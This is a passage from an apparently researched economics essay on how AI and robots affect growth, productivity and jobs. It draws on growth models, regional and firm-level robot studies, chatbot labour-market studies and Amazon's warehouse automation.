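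The weakest input is the record of which tasks machines did and when. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated them. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth. In the January draft, they called ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. The spread of machines to new tasks plausibly accounts for much of modern growth, but any particular percentage is less credible.

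The accounting also doesn't separate robots from software. A combine harvester and a payroll program both count as capital, and both took over tasks that people used to do. The history is evidence that automation has spread to more kinds of work, whether through physical machines or software.

### What they infer for AI

Jones and Tonetti begin with extreme cases. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by about 1% if it is 0.3. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50% and 18%, respectively.

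These figures are low partly because they don't account for people moving into other work after losing desk jobs. Epoch AI's estimate that GDP would nearly double included such moves, which explains much of the difference.

Jones and Tonetti's full model adds research. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which produces more ideas. If automation continues at the pace of the private business sector, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. If instead the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the rate in the first version, then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this second version becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy.

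Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If people must always do about 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. On the path based on private business, whether machines ever take over the last tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

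Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades. Some are physical, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, but they also include negotiating a delicate business deal. A weak link is any task that remains slow and essential, physical or not.

### The same ceiling for robots

The two-input formula is symmetric, so with r = −1 and a = 0.5, unlimited robots and a fixed amount of thinking can also at most double output. For example, a factory with a million machines could still be short of the thinking needed to decide what they should make.

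At an elasticity of 0.5, making one input unlimited can multiply output by at most 1 divided by the other input's share of income. Physical work accounts for about 30% of US wages, by the previous section's estimate. Treating wage shares as income shares, unlimited thinking would raise output to at most 3.3 times its current level, and unlimited physical work to only 1.4 times. If every job that requires someone to be present counts as physical, the share is 54%, and the limits are 1.9 and 2.2 times. Complementarity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer robots. The argument for them depends on software getting cheap first, so that physical work is the scarce input by the time robots improve.

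Most people who write about this expect computers to take over cognitive work before physical work. They often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for machines, while chess and algebra are not. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. In between, workers keep about half of all income. The example illustrates such a gap, but its length of about 80 years follows directly from an assumption that physical work needs ten million times as much computation as cognitive work. No one knows whether that ratio is close to right, and motors and hands may matter more than computation.

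The wait could also be much shorter. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case in a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and that energy would then be a likelier limit. The blogger rejects slow growth but accepts most of the case for robots, since the boom begins when machines can do the physical tasks. The forecast therefore also depends on when robots arrive, and the main evidence for the 2030 date is a trend in how long a task AI can complete on a computer, which the blogger assumes will carry over to physical work.

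### How little anyone knows about the elasticity

Both pairs of researchers rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey with a mean estimate of 0.3 and recent studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because a firm that buys more machines can also give them new tasks. This makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

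The estimates are for capital and labour, which don't correspond to thinking and physical work, since a plumber counts as labour and a server as capital. They also come from ordinary differences in wages and machine prices, which are a poor guide to what happens when thinking becomes a thousand times as plentiful. Even within the range of 0.3 to 0.6, the maximum gain in the table varies from 35% to 183%.

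The share of income going to computers is a more direct clue. Jones and Tonetti found that it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen. This is the paper's best evidence for an elasticity of substitution below 1. Still, those computers mostly helped office workers rather than replacing them, and the data miss most of the current spending on AI data centres.

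The elasticity may also change. A video call can now replace a business trip, which was not true in 1980, and Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones. *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation affects growth, also uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour combine, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time.

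There is no agreement on what counts as a physical input. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes computers as well as robots in physical capital, and its other input is the thinking that people or AI do with them. Under that definition, a shortage of chips can limit what cheap AI adds, just as a shortage of robot arms can. A bottleneck in physical capital would then be a reason to build data centres as well as robots.

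### Getting more from the same workers and machines

People who expect more from software can reply that, whatever the elasticity, better thinking also raises the output of existing workers and machines. If a haulage firm's trucks run half empty, better planning could in principle double what they carry without adding trucks or drivers. Better thinking could also reduce breakdowns in a factory, or let an inexperienced electrician do an expert's job with directions from AI.

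Kording and Marinescu already account for much of this. They define intelligence as using effectors less wastefully, and they agree that smarter controllers can speed up a car plant and reduce scrap. But mechanical limits and safety rules remain, a production line runs no faster than its slowest station, and a full truck can't carry more. Better control can raise output only up to these limits, and nobody has measured how far below them most firms are now.

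Inventing a better truck, by contrast, raises the maximum itself. If new tools and designs let the same people and machines do 30% more physical work, the maximum in the example with r = −1 rises from 2 to 2.6, and further improvements raise it again. Kording and Marinescu leave this effect out of their simulations by holding the productivity of the physical sector constant. Jones and Tonetti include it, but in their model every idea improves all machines at the same rate.

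Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies have the strongest reason to direct research at the bottleneck, because relieving it earns the most. In the two-input example, a tenfold increase in thinking makes physical work 3.3 times as valuable, so a firm with plenty of cheap thinking would use it to make physical work less scarce. Coey also doubts that machines and people are simple substitutes within a task. If they often do a task together, better software would speed up the weak links before it replaced anyone.

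This seems to me the most serious problem for the idea of a fixed ceiling, but it is hard to quantify, and Coey acknowledges offering no model. Directed research would raise the ceiling faster than Jones and Tonetti assume, but some of that research is also physical work, such as building a new robot hand and testing its grip many times before a firm will buy ten thousand of them.

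## What industrial robots and language models have done to productivity and jobs

Economists have about thirty years of data on industrial robots, enough to show effects on whole industries and regions. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so studies of language models cover a few years at most. The models have also improved so much that results from 2023 are already partly out of date.

### Productivity in industries with robots

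In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2015) made the first systematic estimate of how industrial robots affect productivity, using data on 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. The average number of robots per million hours of work rose from 0.58 to 1.48 in that period, while robot prices fell steeply. Productivity grew faster in the industries and countries where robot use grew faster. They calculated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which averaged 2%. In the published version, Graetz and Michaels (2018) put the figure at 0.37 and added that robots had lowered the prices of what these industries sold.

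Nicholas Crafts's estimate for steam in Britain is almost the same, at 0.35 points a year, but steam's contribution lasted about four times as long. Computers and communications equipment added more, at 0.6 points a year in the European Union and 1.0 in the United States between 1995 and 2005. But firms also had much more of that equipment, and Graetz and Michaels estimate that its services were worth at least five times those of robots. The contribution from robots was therefore fairly large for their cost.

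Industries that are growing anyway might buy more robots, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of robots on productivity. To guard against this, Graetz and Michaels identified the US occupations in 1980 whose work robots could at least partly do by 2012. Industries that had relied more on these occupations in 1980 bought more robots once prices fell. When the researchers used only the increase in robots predicted by this reliance, they again found that robots raised productivity.

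The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots raised productivity by about 5% over the 14 years. Robot use rose by about 1.5 robots per 1,000 workers, assuming a full-time worker puts in 1,700 hours a year. Together, these figures imply that each extra robot added as much output as 33 average workers. Few welding robots could do that, even running day and night. Graetz and Michaels got similar results when they allowed for changes in other inputs, but firms that buy robots may also redesign their products or reorganise their factories, and the 5% would include any productivity gains from those changes.

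They also found that each further increase in robot use added less to productivity. Total hours of work did not change significantly, but they found some evidence that low-skilled workers, and to a lesser extent middle-skilled workers, lost hours.

### Why some regions lost jobs and others did not

An unchanged total can hide large local losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, looked for these in US commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. According to MIT Sloan, they used data on robots in 19 industries and on 722 zones. Nobody counts the robots in each zone, so they inferred each zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

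predicted exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added nationally per worker in that industry)

If carmakers nationally add 100 robots per 1,000 workers, and a fifth of a town's jobs are in carmaking, the town's predicted exposure rises by 20 robots per 1,000 workers. A town with only hotels and hospitals has almost no exposure. The method is to compare how jobs and wages changed in the two towns.

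Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated a local loss of about 5.6 workers per robot. That is a large effect per robot, but MIT Sloan reported that the US had only one robot per 1,000 workers in 2007, even after the stock had quadrupled since 1993. The whole increase would have lowered the employment rate by about 0.15 points, much less than an ordinary recession does.

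Germany added far more robots and lost no jobs overall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014, when average exposure rose by 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers. An area at the 75th percentile of exposure ended up with about 100 additional jobs compared with one at the 25th percentile, a difference that is not statistically different from zero.

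*German Robots*, an earlier version of the study by Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs. This amounted to roughly 275,000 jobs, or almost 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period. New service jobs, many in firms that serve other businesses, made up for the loss.

People who already worked in the factories were more likely to keep a job there, often in a new and better-paid role. Most of the adjustment came from factories hiring fewer young people, who started out in services instead. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a lot of earnings and did not easily recover them.

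Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing job losses were mainly in areas with weaker unions, which may help explain why the United States did worse. Exports are another possible reason. If German carmakers use robots to cut costs and sell more cars in France, some of the lost jobs are in France, and data on German regions don't include them.

Comparing regions also misses any benefit they all share. When robots make cars cheaper, people in the town with only hotels and hospitals pay less for a car too. They may spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs. Because this happens in both towns, it cancels out of the comparison. The US estimates are better evidence about which places did worse than others than about how many jobs robots destroyed in total.

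### Firms that buy robots and their competitors

Studies of individual firms show that firms usually hire more people after they buy robots. This seems to contradict the US regional results, but both can be right, as a simple example shows.

Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and make 100 doors a day. One buys robots, needs 20% less labour per door and cuts its prices. Its sales rise to 140 doors, for which it needs 112 people. Its competitor's sales fall to 70 doors, and it keeps 70 people. Together they now make 210 doors a day with 182 workers, so the industry has lost 18 jobs even though the firm with robots has added 12. A researcher who compared the firm with robots to its competitor would find a gap of 42 jobs, 30 of which are jobs the competitor lost.

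Employment in the industry could also have risen if lower prices had led people to buy many more doors. In Graetz and Michaels's model, employment in the sector that uses robots rises if customers switch to its products more easily than firms switch from workers to robots (both are elasticities of substitution).

The table compares firms that adopted robots with similar firms that did not.

| Country | Period | Output of adopters | Employment of adopters | Fall in labour's share of costs or value added |
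|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1990–2016 | 20–25% higher | about 10% higher | 5–7 points |
| France | 2010–2015 | 20% higher | 11% higher | 4 points |
| Netherlands | 2009–2020 | about 15% higher | 4% higher | about 5 points |

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), a study of French manufacturing, gives the clearest account of what happened to robot adopters' competitors. Only 598 of the 55,390 firms in the study adopted robots, but these employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. When adopters' share of a competing firm's market rose by 10 percentage points, that firm's employment fell by 2.5%. In the average industry, growth at adopters raised employment by 0.7% and losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%. This calculation leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries.

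VoxEU's *Robots and firms* summarises research by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, who used a yearly survey of around 1,900 Spanish manufacturers. Firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive beforehand, so the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled them. Competitors lost jobs in Spain too, with employment at firms without robots falling by 10% when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to half.

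The two studies disagree about TFP. Koch and his co-authors estimate that the TFP of their Spanish firms tripled between 1990 and 2016 and would only have doubled without robots. In France, adopters' TFP rose by 2.4% in five years relative to other firms, and the gain disappeared when Acemoglu and his co-authors gave large firms more weight. Output per hour still rose, by 4% to 10%, though the lower figure is not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if robots mostly replaced labour with capital at a similar cost. The French result seems a safer guide, because the Spanish TFP figures come from firms that survived all 26 years, which were probably better run than most.

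In *Robots and Workers*, the newest European study, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch firms' robot imports to tax records for 333,000 people. After a firm adopted robots, wages were 5.4% lower for workers whose tasks robots could do and 3.4% higher for other workers at the firm. But much of this came from differences between the people these firms employed. Comparing each worker's pay with their own earlier pay shrinks the effects to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported robots worth about €2,500 in total, a low threshold, but other thresholds gave similar results.

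*Robots and Work* extends the US evidence to 2022. Manufacturing plants that adopted robots increased employment by 15% compared with similar plants, while non-adopters lost jobs. Across whole industries, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a worse outcome for workers in US regions, but their data end before this study's begin, and plants may have used robots differently in the later period.

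### Language models and the pay of people who use them

Controlled studies of language models measure only how quickly people finish a task with and without one. The time savings ranged from 14% in the customer-support experiment that Acemoglu used to about half in Anthropic's robot-dog exercise, and they depend on the model as well as the task. AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, so an experiment with a 2023 model is poor evidence of how much time models save programmers today.

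Even an up-to-date experiment would not show what people do with the time they save. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but the client still takes two weeks to answer, the deal closes only slightly sooner.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They covered 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, such as accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who had not.

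Most employers had already taken steps to adopt chatbots. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT came out, users' earnings and hours had not changed. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied or among people who used chatbots every day.

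Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, which helps explain why their hours stayed the same. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking what a chatbot had written. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupations. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

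Chatbots may have raised productivity despite this result, because an employer can keep the whole gain, or pass it on to customers, without changing anyone's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' revenue only up to 2022, so they could not check whether workplaces with chatbots produced more. The pay records stop in December 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

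The most worrying US evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and hardly at all from dismissals. Older workers show no comparable gap.

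Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employment in their sample rose by 6% overall, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

They say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the gap has kept growing long after US interest rates peaked, which makes expensive credit a less likely explanation. The losses are also mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work.

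Evidence from Denmark casts doubt on the AI explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline there among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that had encouraged chatbot use than at those that had not. If chatbots were replacing young workers in 2024, the losses should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged them to use chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that such comparisons also have weaknesses, since a firm may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. Their data also run 18 months longer than the Danish data. It seems likely that AI now accounts for some of the US gap, but much less certain that AI accounted for most of the gap in 2023 and 2024.

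Studies of US pay contradict each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted employment rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. They found the largest drop, 24.3%, among service workers and none among top earners. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could be mistaken for an effect of AI, so the wage result needs stronger evidence.

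Reports from autumn 2026 are just as mixed. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October analysis (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Anthropic found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026). Irwin and Brown suggested that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment (*1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

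In *A weakening labor market*, Gould reported that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, while unemployment fell slightly to 4.0%. These figures would be consistent with an effect from AI, but a shrinking labour force alone could also produce them.

### How much firms spend on robots and on AI

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, an increase of 11%. The total grew by about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

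Nearly all the growth in installations came from China, which installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024. The rest of the world installed about 246,000 in both years. The United States was second with almost 38,500, up 12%, but Japan's installations fell by 19% and Germany's by 8%. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year.

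These figures leave out most mobile robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts professional service robots separately. It reports that almost 250,000 were shipped in 2025, up 24%. The largest group, at 117,000, moves goods around warehouses and other sites. Humanoids still sell in much smaller numbers.

The industrial robot market is small in dollar terms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued the world's installations at a record $16.7 billion, or around $30,000 per robot. Nvidia takes in $16.7 billion every 13 days, based on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

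The comparison somewhat understates spending on robots, because buyers also pay for installation and programming. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen mention total costs of up to $50,000 to $100,000 per robot. At $100,000 each, the 600,000 robots installed in 2025 would have cost $60 billion, about half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. Nvidia's chips are also only part of the cost of a data centre, and Hamel's figure for all AI infrastructure was more than $1 trillion.

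This spending shows what investors expect from AI, but it is weak evidence of what AI has already done. Robot buyers mostly know how much a welding arm will save them, because other factories have used such arms for decades. Companies building data centres, by contrast, are betting on uses that may not exist yet.

### Building AI and using it

A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, of which $6 billion goes on imported chips. US GDP that year is $4 billion higher, because imports don't count as US output. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, it adds another $4 billion to GDP but nothing to growth, since the amount is the same. Construction therefore raises growth only while spending keeps rising.

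The effect of using AI should show up mainly in productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had revised its estimate upwards, partly because of business investment in AI and partly because consumers had spent more. But output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

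Productivity growth of 2.1% is only slightly above the 1.9% average that Epoch AI gives for 1988 to 2022. If AI accounted for the whole difference, it would be adding 0.2 percentage points a year, less than Graetz and Michaels's estimate for robots. This comparison is very rough. The increase would be larger if measured against the 2010s, when productivity grew more slowly. Some of the increase would also come from construction, as workers get more equipment and chip design companies earn more per employee.

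Official statistics may miss some of the benefit for now. When a firm's staff spend months learning to use AI and rewriting procedures, the firm pays for those hours but has nothing extra to sell at first. Measured productivity falls, then rises when the new procedures start to work. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, and Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces are in the early part of one. That is plausible, but a technology that will never raise productivity much would look the same at this stage.

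Workers' share of national income has also fallen. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). If the share for the whole year is below half, it will be the first time since records began in 1929. The robot studies found a falling labour share at firms that automated, and the same thing could be happening across the economy, but the construction boom could lower the share too. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, and profits like that reduce workers' share even if the chips don't replace any workers.

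Spending on new robots has hardly any direct effect on the US economy, so any large effect must come from their use. Even at $100,000 each, the robots that US factories installed in 2025 would have cost less than $4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP.

### Comparing the two records

The robot studies cover periods of 5 to 26 years and measure output and employment in industries, regions and firms. The studies of language models cover less than four years and measure how fast people work, what they earn and whether firms hire them. None has yet compared the growth of whole industries across many countries over more than a decade, as Graetz and Michaels did for robots, so their estimate of 0.36 points a year has no real counterpart for language models.

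The effects of robots also took time to appear. Koch and his co-authors found most of the output gains within four years of adoption, and most firms hadn't adopted robots. At a similar age, language models already have far more users than robots ever had buyers, but many firms have only just begun to change how they work. The robot data mostly describe factory arms that repeat a programmed motion, so they are weak evidence about a robot that can learn a new task in an unfamiliar kitchen.

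The evidence on robots and language models is most comparable at the level of firms and workplaces, where researchers have compared adopters of each with similar non-adopters. Firms with robots expanded employment by 4% to 15%, while Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not expand relative to others.

One reason may be that the others had chatbots too. Even where employers did nothing to promote them, about 40% of workers had used one at work. A robot can also give its owner a cost advantage for years, because competitors have to find the money, redesign a production line and train people to use the robot, whereas they can subscribe to the same chatbot that afternoon. Competition would then pass much of the gain from chatbots on to customers through lower prices or better service, and the gain would not show up in comparisons between firms.

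## What warehouse robots have changed

Few firms have had as long as Amazon to turn robots into a cost advantage. In 2012 it paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which made wheeled robots that carry shelves around a warehouse. Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, so Sexton's figure of 750,000 is out of date. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2026 letter to shareholders that the company was still in the "early stages" of using robotics. Amazon still has more than 1.5 million employees.

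### An item's route through the building

A paperback, for example, reaches a stowing station in a plastic tote, mixed with other stock. A worker takes it out, checks it for damage, finds room for it in a pod and pushes it in. A pod is a four-sided fabric bookcase divided into small bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep the contents in. The bins hold whatever fits, so the paperback may end up between a toy and a bag of socks. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a study by Amazon's own engineers, reports that people stow items this way more than 14 billion times a year.

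A wheeled robot then carries the pod into the storage area. When somebody orders the book, a robot brings the pod to a station at the edge of the area, where a worker picks the book out. Robot arms do some of the picking. Sparrow, an arm at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, can handle a selection of 200 million products, according to *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024). Another robot, Vulcan, uses a camera and a suction cup to take items out of the pods. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) shows one at work.

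After a worker or a machine packs the book, people do little more with it. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that people at Shreveport barely touch an item once it is in a package, in an article that the blogger apicciano reposted at length in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. In a warehouse near Nashville that Del Rey visited, arms with suction cups lift parcels from a pile and set each one on a small wheeled robot, which drives it towards the loading docks. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that a larger robot, Proteus, moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms around the dock area at 25 US sites. People then load the trucks.

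Machines do most of the carrying, while people do most of the handling and deal with problems. Del Rey's tour started late because one of the robot systems had broken down, and the visitors later saw a worker steer a stalled robot with a joystick. According to Stenlund (2026), in the Swedish news report *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, automation at a site in Tracy, California, has given workers more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting to do but has not made them redundant so far.

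### Bringing the shelves to the workers

Before Amazon had Kiva's robots, its pickers walked 10 to 20 miles a day. At three miles an hour, 15 miles takes five hours, or half of a ten-hour shift. If a picker needs nine seconds to take an item off a shelf and another nine to walk to the next shelf, she picks 200 items an hour. She could pick 400 if robots always brought the next shelf to her by the time she was ready for it.

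A robot may still take minutes to bring a shelf to the picker, but the picker doesn't have to wait as long as enough robots are on their way at once. The robots' job is also fairly easy, because they follow markers on a flat floor, lift shelves of a standard shape, and never have to grasp a product. This helps explain why Amazon could use them on a large scale years before it had a robot that could stow products.

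Del Rey reported that Amazon expected workers to use the time they saved to pick more items an hour, which meant more repetitive movement. A 2025 study in the journal ILR Review found that severe injuries were 40% lower in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77% higher, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese news report.

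With most of the walking gone, workers spent most of their time stowing and picking. These tasks became what Jones and Tonetti would call the weak links, and both require something like a hand.

### The 2015 picking contest

In 2015 Amazon's first Picking Challenge tested how close robots were to doing the picking. Each of the 26 teams' robots had 20 minutes to take 12 items out of a pod. The teams knew in advance which 25 products might be in it, and the pods were much emptier than those in a real warehouse.

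The winning robot in the first Amazon Picking Challenge, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten items correctly and one incorrectly. About half the teams scored nothing. One robot wound its vacuum hose around its own arm, and another team taped an umbrella to its robot because the lights in the hall were too bright. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) puts the best robot at about 30 items an hour with a failure rate of 16%. A person doing a harder version of the task picks about 400 an hour with very few errors.

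### A robot that stows almost as fast as people

Ten years later, Hudson and colleagues reported on a robot that stows items in a working Amazon warehouse. Its design splits the job between several specialised machines.

A worker takes each item out of its tote, checks it, and sets aside anything the robot cannot handle, such as liquids. A conveyor carries the rest to one of three robot cells, each with a rack that holds 32 items. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and software estimates how much room each bin would have if the robot pushed the contents together. The software then chooses an item, a bin and a way to put the item in.

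One machine pulls the elastic bands aside. An arm holds the item between two paddles, which have small conveyor belts on their inner surfaces. If necessary, the arm first sweeps the bin's contents to one side with a thin metal plank, and force sensors measure whether this has made enough room. If there is enough room, the belts slide the item into the bin. Otherwise, the robot keeps hold of the item and sends it back to the rack.

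In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. The comparison probably overstates the robots' relative speed a little, because people also had to stow the items that the robots could not take.

Human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. The table separates attempts where the robot used existing space from those where it had to make room with the plank.

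| Method | Share of attempts | Success | Robot kept the item and gave up | Drop, damage or other defect | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing space | 80% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 10.9 seconds |
| Sweeping with the plank | 20% | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 13.7 seconds |
| All attempts | 100% | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% | |

When a robot gives up on an item, it loses only time, 18 to 20 seconds per attempt on average, but somebody has to deal with a defect. Most defects were items that fell on the floor (3.8% of all attempts), while the robot damaged something in only 0.24%. At 224 items an hour, a defect rate of 4.8% means about 12 defects an hour for each robot. The elastic bands caused about a fifth of the drops, sometimes by flinging an item back out of the bin. Hudson and colleagues think wider use of the robots will depend disproportionately on reducing defects.

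One worker feeds three robot cells, which together stow 672 items an hour, about 2.8 times as many as a person stowing by hand. The actual labour saving is smaller, because that figure leaves out the people who pick up dropped items and repair the machines. Hudson and colleagues also suggest using robots to fill only the top rows of the pods. They estimate that people would then stow 4.5% faster, and nobody would need a stepladder.

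The stowing robot is about seven times as fast as the contest winner, but it has an advantage because stowing allows more choice than picking. A picker has to fetch the specific item a customer ordered, even if it is wedged behind another, while a stower can choose among 32 items and up to 52 bins and leave awkward combinations for later.

That choice greatly affects how fast the robot stows. Based on the times and success rates in the study, a robot that only used existing space would stow about 290 items an hour, and one that only swept would stow about 155. These rates exclude the roughly six seconds it takes to change pods. But a robot that never swept would fill fewer bins and have to change pods more often.

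The standard software ranked the methods by their average success rate. Hudson and colleagues also trained a model on past attempts to predict how likely the robot was to succeed, and how long it would take, for each combination of item, bin and method. The software then chose the combination that most increased the expected number of items per hour. In a randomised test at a single cell, the average rate rose from 307.6 to 326 items an hour. They describe this as a gain of approximately 7%, though the averages differ by 6%. The robot's hardware stayed the same, so the whole gain came from software. However, the model needs new training data whenever engineers change how the robot behaves.

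### Better traffic, and a robot that did not last

Amazon has also used machine learning to direct the robots that carry shelves, which it calls pods. DeepFleet, announced in June 2025, is a group of models that predict how robots will move around a warehouse floor. The version with the best overall results predicts each robot's next action separately, much as a language model predicts the next word. It bases each prediction on that robot, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest squares of floor and the 100 nearest objects, such as pods and charging stations. Amazon knows the rules the robots follow, but it uses these models because simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than they move takes too much computing power.

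Amazon Science reported a 10% gain in the efficiency of the company's robot deployments, which Amazon's original announcement described as a 10% improvement in travel time. If that applied to the whole fleet, it would be equivalent to adding roughly 100,000 robots. This shows how cheap AI can get more out of existing machines, as Kording and Marinescu's model allows. The gain is also limited in the way they describe, because even the best traffic control can only give every robot a clear path.

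Blue Jay was less successful. Amazon announced it in October 2025 as a set of robot arms that could pick, stow and consolidate items in one place, replacing three robotic stations. Amazon was already testing the system in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, credited simulation and AI with cutting development to just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems. In February 2026 Amazon added a note to the announcement that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology.

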